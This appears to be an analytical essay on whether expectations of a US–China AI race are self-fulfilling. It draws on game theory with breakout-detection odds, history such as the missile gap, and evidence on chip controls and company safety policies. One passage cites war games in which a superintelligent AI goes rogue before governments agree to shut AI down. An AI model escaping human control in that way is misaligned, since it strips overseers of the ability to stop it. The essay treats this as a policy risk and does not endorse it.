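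Another of Merton's examples was a war that two nations believe is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it. Those who predicted the war then cite it as proof that they were right from the beginning, which Merton called a "reign of error".

His definition requires the belief to be false at first. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been correct and the depositors right to rush to withdraw their money. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must not realise that they helped cause the result. He also warns that the effect is hard to demonstrate. To demonstrate it for AI, someone would have to know what Beijing would have done if Washington had expected it to cooperate.

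States can also frighten each other without any false rumour. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any country with a coast. This is the security dilemma, and it can cause an arms race even between countries that are content with what they have.

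The dilemma is worse when officials don't realise that others may be afraid of them. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning an attack had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. On that view, any Soviet objection was a sign of guilt. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao worries about a similar pattern today, in which talk of a race leads officials to see even precautions as hostile.

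Jervis also found a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money" and be no better off, but that was better than letting Russia build alone, so the memo recommended building. It never considered that neither country might build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. An American plan that starts from "the Chinese won't pause" also leaves out the possibility that both countries pause.

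### How the argument reached AI

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of talking about one. They discussed how a race could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the "AI arms race" narrative was mistaken and itself created significant new risks. Both works warned mainly about language, and neither argument depended on showing that rivals could keep an agreement.

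Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questioned whether the incentives amounted to an arms race. She thought people had assumed so because the idea of a race is memorable, even when the incentives don't fit one. If building powerful AI might kill everyone, including the builders, a country may have no reason to build it just because a rival might. She also argued that if, as people often say, only China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree.

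Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments will understand this. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy.

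Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed others would. They call this a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Their argument is less persuasive to an official who wants a general technological lead and doubts that superintelligence is coming, or who thinks engineers will easily keep it under control.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argued most directly that expecting a race could cause one. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote, he considers the race to a decisive advantage a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. In an essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence. They thought the race was between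 American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AI to argue against regulation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* went further, saying in 2025 that the arms race already appeared to be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Americans hold a false belief about China and could make it true by acting on it, much as depositors do in Merton's bank run. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't require a false belief, because two governments that each expect the other to race will both race, and both will have predicted correctly. Better information about Chinese plans could solve the first problem, but to solve the second, each government would also need a reason to expect the other to change course.

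### A game in which beliefs change nothing

A simple game shows when such expectations matter. Suppose each government can either slow down or race, and the outcomes have the invented values below. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

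If China slows, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both slowed.

Expectations make no difference here, because an American president who was certain that China would slow down would still do better by racing. "The Chinese won't pause" would be an accurate prediction, but it would not be why the United States raced.

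### How checking makes beliefs matter

Now suppose a country that slows down has some chance, *d*, of discovering in time that the other is racing. If it does, it starts racing too, and both end up with 2.

A country that races while the other slows now gets 2 if it is caught and 5 if it isn't, for an average of 5 − 3*d*. The country that slowed gets 2 if it catches the other and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 2*d*.

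Let *q* be the chance, in one government's opinion, that the other will slow. That government can then compare its two choices:

- Slowing is worth 4*q* + 2*d*(1 − *q*).
- Racing is worth (5 − 3*d*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*).

Slowing is better when the first is larger than the second. Collecting the terms with *q* on one side gives *q*(1 + *d*) > 2(1 − *d*), or

*q* > 2(1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*)

| Chance of catching a breakout in time (*d*) | Value of racing while the other slows | Value of slowing while the other races | How likely the other must be to slow (*q*) |
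|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | No chance is high enough |
| 1/3 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| 9/10 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catching a breakout is below one in three. At exactly one in three, a government that is certain the other will slow gets 4 whether it slows or races. Above one in three, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each side does best to slow if it is confident enough that the other will slow, and to race if it isn't.

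Suppose that each government has an even chance of catching the other if it races. If both think there is a 75% chance that the other will slow, slowing is worth 3.25 to each and racing 3.13, so both slow and each gets 4. If both put the chance at 50%, slowing is worth 2.5 and racing 2.75, so both race and each gets 2. Only the expectations differ between the two cases, since the technology, the inspectors and the payoffs are the same. In both cases, each government sees the other do what it had thought likely enough to act on.

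In this range, pessimism can cause a race that neither side wanted. The calculation overstates the case for restraint because it assumes that a country can restart without losing ground and that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. A false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, so governments would need more confidence than the table shows.

### How pessimism can keep checking from improving

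Pessimism can also do harm when checking is still too poor for an agreement. A government that is sure its rival will race expects a payoff of 2 with or without inspectors, so it has no reason to fund them. If it thought good checking could persuade the rival to slow down, it would compare that 2 with a payoff of 4, and the checking should be worth up to 2 to it.

Suppose today's methods would catch a breakout one time in five. An official who called an agreement infeasible would be right, because an agreement needs the chance to be above one in three. But if the official therefore cancelled research on verification, the chance would stay at one in five and an agreement would still be infeasible ten years later. Unlike the belief that starts Merton's bank run, the official's belief would be true from the start. The official's mistake would be to treat a problem that engineers might solve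 as a permanent fact about China.

Pessimists also need better checking before they will accept an agreement. Rearranging the formula shows that a government will slow only if *d* exceeds (2 − *q*)/(2 + *q*). A government that thinks its rival is 80% likely to hold back needs to catch 43% of breakouts in time, while one that puts the chance at 20% needs to catch 82%. Early versions of a verification system would therefore look promising to the first government but nearly useless to the second, and if the second controls the budget, later versions may never get built.

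Governments that expect a race may still develop tools that could verify an agreement, because those tools have other uses. Washington, for example, already tries to trace smuggled chips to enforce its export controls. Private donors can also pay for early research. But an inspection system needs the consent of both governments, and neither is likely to open its data centres for an agreement it considers impossible.

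### What if one side would rather win?

The more each side thinks it would gain by pulling ahead, the more breakouts inspectors must catch. If an unanswered breakout is worth 8 instead of 5, slowing isn't worthwhile unless inspectors catch more than two-thirds of breakouts, however much the two sides trust each other. That threshold rises to 89% if a breakout is worth 20 and falls to 20% if it is worth 4.5.

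Winning may be worth less than people often assume. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that others rapidly copy what the leader learns. If so, a breakout might bring only a temporary lead. But officials who expect AI to improve itself very quickly will think even a short lead could be decisive.

Better inspection cannot help if one government prefers a race to a mutual slowdown. Suppose that American officials think the danger is small and expect to win, so they value a race at 4.5 and a mutual slowdown at 4. They will race even if they are certain that China would slow down and that inspectors would catch any breakout. Chinese officials who understand this will correctly expect the United States to race, and will race too, even though they would prefer that both countries slow down.

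American leaders may think this way. President Trump dismisses the warnings about AI and wants to win the race, so he seems closer to this case than to the assurance game.

### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

The assurance game is also called a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others catch nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay.

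Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race, because both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. But in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would also gain from cooperating. To establish that AI competition is a stag hunt, Babic and Wong would have to show that neither country would rather race while the other holds back.

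In one of Grace's games, a country spends 1 to build AI, and there is a 50% chance that building it causes a disaster in which each country loses 10. If there is no disaster, a country that built AI alone takes 10 from the other. If the other country doesn't build, building is worth −1 on average and abstaining is worth 0. If the other country does build, building is worth −6 and abstaining −10. Each country should therefore do whatever the other does.

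With the same costs and gains, expecting the other side to race changes what a country should do only if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, both countries should build whatever they expect of each other. Above it, neither should build even if the other does. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and with real ones the limits could fall almost anywhere.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, gives a formula for the lower limit. If nothing happens when both sides pause, a country should prefer not to build alone when

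chance of disaster > value of winning / (value of winning + cost of disaster)

For pausing to be the better choice when the other side has paused, the chance that racing ends in disaster must be above 50% if a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, above 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and above 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because with the other side paused there is nobody to lose to. Fear of losing still matters for an agreement, because it makes each side want to be surer that the other really has paused.

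The post is right that people call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma too readily. But its formula depends on how leaders compare the two outcomes, and many would not compare them in the way the post presents as plausible. One reader pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a leader might accept a much larger risk than the public would.

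Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add differences in strength between the two countries. In their model each government either pauses or races to superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how much each government fears that catastrophe, how much the winner gains and how far apart the two countries are, they could end up in any of four situations:

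| Situation | What the two governments do | Do expectations decide the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | No |
| Preemption | Both race | No |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Yes |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | No |

The self-fulfilling argument applies only to the situation called Trust. Many people in Washington fear the one called Subversion, in which the leader stops out of caution while the follower sees a chance to overtake it. If the United States and China are in that situation, Bessent is right about the Chinese, and American optimism would not change their decision.

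Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption is most likely when the two countries are nearly equal, because a little corner-cutting could then decide the race. This is worrying for AI because the gap between American and Chinese models has become small. A narrow gap may make a freeze fairer, as rough equality in missiles did in 1972, but it also makes cheating more tempting. In their model, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain. If so, each impressive new AI system could make restraint harder by convincing governments that superintelligence is possible.

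They also argue that governments are becoming more likely to pause because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Most of their evidence comes from open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Public fear matters in this game only if it changes what leaders believe or what they think they can get away with.

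### The realist reply

Realists, who hold that states must protect themselves because no world government will, have a good answer to all this. A government can't know what its rival intends, and even a sincere promise may not last. Jervis thinks cooperation is often possible, but he grants that "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power", and that even perfect inspections can't guarantee that a peaceful country will stay peaceful.

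The risk adds up over the life of an agreement. Suppose Washington is sure China's present leaders would slow down, but sees a 10% chance each year that they will change their minds or lose power to others who would race. The chance that China is still slowing after five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. By the earlier table, that is too low for Washington to slow down if inspectors catch half of all breakouts, but high enough if they catch two-thirds. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger, because it treats a country that breaks out in the fifth year as if it had raced from the start.

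Trust can also be a mistake. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s believed misplaced fear had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited Germany if it had been insecure, but Germany was aggressive and the policy helped it. Conflict also doesn't always come from misunderstanding. Gan cites work by the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas showing that rivals may fight even when they understand each other perfectly, because an advantage won today continues to benefit the winner later.

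These objections are strong against relying on goodwill but weaker against an agreement with good checking. Jervis argues that countries can wait to see what a rival does if being cheated would not ruin them. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. People in the AI debate disagree in the same way, and who is right depends on how much time a country would have to respond to a breakout.

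Realists are also right that words alone should not change anyone's expectations much. With an even chance of catching a breakout, whether the United States slows or races, it is better off if China slows. Its payoff is 4 instead of 1 if it slows too, and 3.5 instead of 2 if it races. China has the same incentive, so either government would promise to slow in order to persuade the other to do so, even if it secretly planned to race.

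Merton doubted that publicity campaigns could break a self-fulfilling prophecy. People have to abandon the original belief, and he thought they seldom do so just because someone tells them it is false. Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. The two governments could start by exchanging counts of the chips in a few data centres and letting inspectors check them. If one government lied, the other would lose little and would know not to sign anything larger.

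## Has the belief that no agreement is possible changed what governments and companies do?

It is hard to find decisions that officials or executives made because they thought China would never agree to slow down, and showing that pessimism has fed an AI race would require such decisions. There is much more evidence that people acted on a related belief, that the United States is in a race with China and must win it.

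The belief that the United States and China are in an AI race often goes together with the belief that they cannot agree to slow down. But an official can think the race is real and still want to end it by agreement, as Reagan did with missiles. Critics of American policy often give evidence about the first belief and draw conclusions about the second.

### Preparations nobody made

Officials who think a deal is impossible have little reason to staff a negotiation or plan for one. This is consistent with what happened after the two governments met in Geneva in 2024. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round of talks never made it onto the agenda after Trump returned to office, and the governments agreed to resume the dialogue only in May 2026. The field of research on how to verify an agreement also remained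 very small.

But Trump dropped many of his predecessor's AI policies, and he might have dropped the dialogue with China regardless of his view of the country. Governments also fail to prepare for things they consider quite likely, such as pandemics. Nobody has published a memo or budget decision in which an official refused to prepare because Beijing would never agree, so it is plausible but unproven that this belief kept governments from preparing.

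### Chip controls and China's drive for self-reliance

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it later tightened the rules several times. The Cairo Review describes how, in April 2025, the Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. The administration relented that summer.

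Belief in a race influenced these controls. Transformer traces them partly to officials who thought that human-level AI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. But the administration also wanted to keep the chips from China's armed forces and surveillance agencies, which would have been a reason for controls even if a deal on AI had looked possible.

China responded by relying more on its own chips. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao wrote that outside controls were speeding up China's efforts to innovate at home.

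The clearest sign of distrust came when Washington loosened its rules on selling chips to China. By May 2026 it had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in all. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so these chips would have equalled roughly a quarter of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks China can use. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China "chose not to" buy them because it wanted to develop its own. Fudan University blamed the American terms, which gave Washington a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials feared someone might tamper with them.

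But China wanted its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, points out that Beijing's national chip fund and its "Made in China 2025" plan began years earlier. The controls probably mattered most by giving Chinese chipmakers customers. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to help Huawei improve its chips while they could buy better ones from Nvidia.

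China's response to chip controls is also hard to separate from the rest of the trade war. The Cairo Review counts China's restrictions on rare earths as retaliation for American controls, but the April 2025 restrictions came days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

The controls may have slowed China's AI development while also making China less willing to slow down by choice. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Someone who wants a slowdown could therefore reasonably support or oppose the controls.

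There is a little direct evidence that American policy weakened China's advocates of restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. One remark can't show how much influence those people had before the plan.

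### A useful argument for companies

American companies have used fear of China to seek money and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

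Transformer found many later examples. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. A campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it thinks would help China overtake the United States.

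It is harder to show that the argument changed any result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he said he objected to it because it singled out large models without considering how risky their uses were. Companies also have many other reasons to resist regulation, and would probably have opposed the bill even if China had no AI industry.

Companies use the same fear to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to block chip sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, which suggests that companies often start from their own interests and then find an argument about China to support them.

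The Transformer article is not neutral, because it draws on its author's work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. But its examples are specific and mostly on the public record, and it criticises organisations that share Transformer's main funder.

The lobbying has made cooperation more awkward to propose. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, accused American lawmakers like Sanders of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Xiao argues that talk of a race makes any cooperation look like giving up an advantage. Yet such attacks did not stop the government from planning AI talks with China, which Bessent was describing publicly within weeks of the panel.

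### A safety promise that depends on rivals

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed its promise partly because of what it expected its rivals to do.

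The new policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match them and delay until it can.
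- If a competitor finds a much better protection that costs no more to use, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is exactly when people worry most about a race.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons as well in its post announcing the change. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. For example, RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

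These problems would have remained even if every rival had been careful. But according to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The explanation did not name China. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and an American law could hold all of them to the same standard. The episode is good evidence that a company can weaken a safety commitment because it expects others to race, but weak evidence about the effect of believing that no agreement with Beijing is possible.

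Breaking a promise can also lower expectations further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had gone back on its word, and that some now considered such promises from any lab worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. It is unclear whether another company has weakened its policy for this reason, and both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work later in the year.

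### Slow China in May, slow everyone in June

Dario Amodei is the clearest case of someone who doubted that an agreement was possible and recommended a different policy. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would carry on, and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. He also called for the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools, which he described as "perhaps the most important single action we can take".

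He opposed the chip sales partly because he had doubts about an agreement. He also feared that the Chinese government would use powerful AI to control its own people and dominate other countries, and would probably have opposed the sales for that reason alone.

On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published *2028*. It urged Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off China's access to foreign data centres and punish companies that copy American models. It said these measures might let the United States and its allies "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Three weeks later, the company said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did too.

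Anthropic has argued that the two positions are compatible since at least February 2025. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". But he said that if export controls gave the United States a two-year lead, it could perhaps spend six months of it making its systems safe. He admitted that this might not work.

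Anthropic added two arguments in *2028*. The first is that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. The second is that talks with China about safety have the best chance when the United States is far ahead. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed export controls among the measures that "preserve optionality". On this view, Washington should hold China back until there is an agreement it can check, and then both countries should slow down.

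The positions are logically consistent, as NATO's were when it offered to cancel the missiles it was preparing to install. But the plan has a weakness, because a two-year lead over China gives an American company time to be careful only if other American companies wait too. Anthropic's own safety policy promises to delay when the company is in the lead, but that promise wouldn't apply if OpenAI were a month behind, however far behind the Chinese were. Alex Amadori similarly objected on LessWrong that a group of democracies trying to win the race would still have to cut corners.

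Chinese officials could read the May paper as a plan to hold their country back and the June paper as another way to do so. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had also reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

Some Americans were suspicious too. According to Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic wanted people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's papers on China to religious doctrine, arguing that they ignore contrary evidence.

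Pessimism about an agreement has affected what Anthropic's leaders recommend, but they have changed their minds at least once. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Congress in 2025 that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient (*Testimony of Jack Clark*). A year later he co-wrote the essay on what a pause would require.

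### An offer neither side has made

Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on frontier training to the other, perhaps because officials who are sure of a refusal seldom ask. According to Fudan University, Bessent said in May that the talks were meant to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This moved the discussion away from what the two states themselves should give up.

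There are other good explanations for the missing offer. Trump doesn't want a slowdown anyway. Negotiators often begin with a shared enemy because that is easier. One side may have raised limits in private. It is easy to document that the offer is missing, but not why.

### Two earlier races that began with mistakes

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin the previous December, so the fear was reasonable, and it helped start the Manhattan Project. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists continued with much smaller reactor experiments.

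American investigators learned this from papers they found in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project because his reason for joining no longer applied, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, it had already spent heavily on the project, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

The American project did not cause a German one, so this was not a self-fulfilling belief in the usual sense. But the project did help start a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one. Soviet spies were already sending similar warnings, so Stalin would probably have found out soon anyway.

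The "missile gap" is closer to what critics of the AI race describe. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead.

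Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had wanted more, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness. It then built intercontinental ones, and by the early 1970s it had more launchers than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of this was a response to the Americans. Soviet leaders wanted to catch up anyway, and being forced to retreat over Cuba gave them another reason.

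In both cases the United States kept building after it learned the truth, because the programme had gained other purposes and supporters. If the same is true of AI, better information about China would do less to slow American companies than critics of the race hope. The comparison is imperfect, because Americans had misjudged what their rivals had built, while Bessent's prediction is about what China would agree to, which satellites cannot observe.

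### Does talk of a race change public opinion?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles, while a control group read none. One article urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

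The researchers then asked participants whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). The article about staying ahead made little difference to either answer. The plain warning about war reduced support for military investment but did not clearly increase support for cooperation.

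This is some evidence against the idea that nationalist messages easily turn the public against cooperation. But the control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of race language by itself. The survey is also eight years old, and a few officials make most of the relevant decisions.

### What would have happened anyway?

China's ambitions came before most American talk of an AI race. In 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer dates American fears of losing a race to that plan. The American belief in a race was thus partly a response to what China had announced, though American technology had already influenced Beijing. In 2016 a Google DeepMind program had beaten one of the world's best Go players.

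The belief that no agreement is possible has not clearly pushed China into a race to superintelligence. If it had, the Chinese government would probably have gathered the country's scarce chips into one large project. The publication Transformer found no concerted move to do so. In its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

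American companies would also race each other if China had no AI industry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a competing chatbot within months, when no Chinese company was close to the frontier. Private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States than in China, according to figures that Fudan University cites. Fortune (2026) reported that after the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic competed to look more concerned about safety, but tried not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival.

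The two governments started talking in 2026, although officials on both sides doubted that the talks would achieve much. Pessimism about a slowdown evidently did not rule out an incident channel, but it may have kept limits on training off the agenda.

| Possible effect of pessimism | What is documented | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Less preparation | A long gap in talks and little verification research | That doubts about China caused either |
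| Policies that alarm China | Belief in a race influenced chip controls, and China relied more on its own chips | That China would otherwise have been readier to slow down |
| Lobbying | Companies repeatedly used China to oppose regulation and seek support | That the argument decided what governments did |
| Weaker safety promises | Anthropic dropped its pause promise partly because of what it expected from rivals | That doubts about a deal with China played a part |
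| Offers not made | Neither government has publicly proposed a training limit to the other | That either stayed silent because it expected a refusal |

The belief's best-documented effects are on people who were already worried about AI. Amodei, for example, thought that slowing down might make AI safer, but he doubted that China would join, so he spent years arguing for a bigger lead instead. A president who wants to win, or a company that wants fewer rules, would probably have behaved much the same even if they had thought an agreement with China was possible.

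## How should governments plan when the chance of an agreement is unknown?

Officials have to decide what to build, fund and regulate long before they can know whether China would accept a slowdown. They could rule out an agreement, count on one, or prepare for either outcome. The arguments for ruling out an agreement are better than critics of the AI race usually admit.

### The case for planning without an agreement

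The most serious danger of hoping for an agreement is that one country holds back and the other doesn't. In its outlook for 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations put the American lead at seven months, so a six-month pause that Beijing didn't match could use up nearly all of it. The R Street Institute warns that other countries could use American restraint to catch up or move ahead.

Talks carry risks too. R Street worries that they could drift towards enforceable limits because negotiators want something to announce at a summit. It is especially wary of the Treasury, which is used to negotiating over tariffs and currencies and, in its view, should not set technical rules for AI safety. China might also use the talks to stall. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that Chinese leaders think time is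 on their side. If he is right, they would see no loss in drawing out the talks.

Work on a treaty also takes people away from safeguards that don't need China's consent. After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do to ordinary software, the Treasury helped the 11 largest American banks repair their systems, Lawder reported. Anthropic's own programme for strengthening defences grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Those repairs help protect against criminals as well as foreign governments, and would still do so if a treaty collapsed.

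An agreement might also come too late. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent system had gone rogue. A government that had relied on an agreement alone would have had no protection until then.

These are convincing reasons not to rely on an agreement, but much weaker reasons not to prepare for one, because a government can design inspections without stopping any training runs. And if leaders tend to order a shutdown only in an emergency, they will need to have the tools for it ready beforehand.

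### Bargaining from a lead

Bessent's alternative is for the United States to stay ahead and negotiate from that position. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he didn't think the talks would be happening if China had the lead.

Bessent may be right that a leading China would see no need to talk, but by the same reasoning a leading America may see no need to give anything up. When asked which country was less likely to want a deal, Kokotajlo leaned towards the United States for this reason, though not strongly. A lead helps in bargaining only if the leading country is willing to trade some of it away. But Bessent talked about putting American best practices and values into the guardrails and then rolling them out "to the world", which gives Beijing little reason to accept a limit.

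Export controls are the main way to protect the American lead, and the Council on Foreign Relations calls them the only American tool that can slow China's AI development. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants them tightened and thinks the two countries could still cooperate on safety. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he would even like the talks to produce some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

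Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of smuggling. Suppose both governments wanted a deal, but smugglers had brought chips into China that even Beijing couldn't find. Chinese officials could not prove they weren't running a secret project, and the Americans would have good reason to doubt them. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

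An American lead in AI can help a later agreement if Washington names the limits it would accept in return and keeps track of the chips. If officials treat the lead as the goal, it makes an agreement less likely, because Beijing will expect any American offer to keep China behind.

### Threatening sabotage

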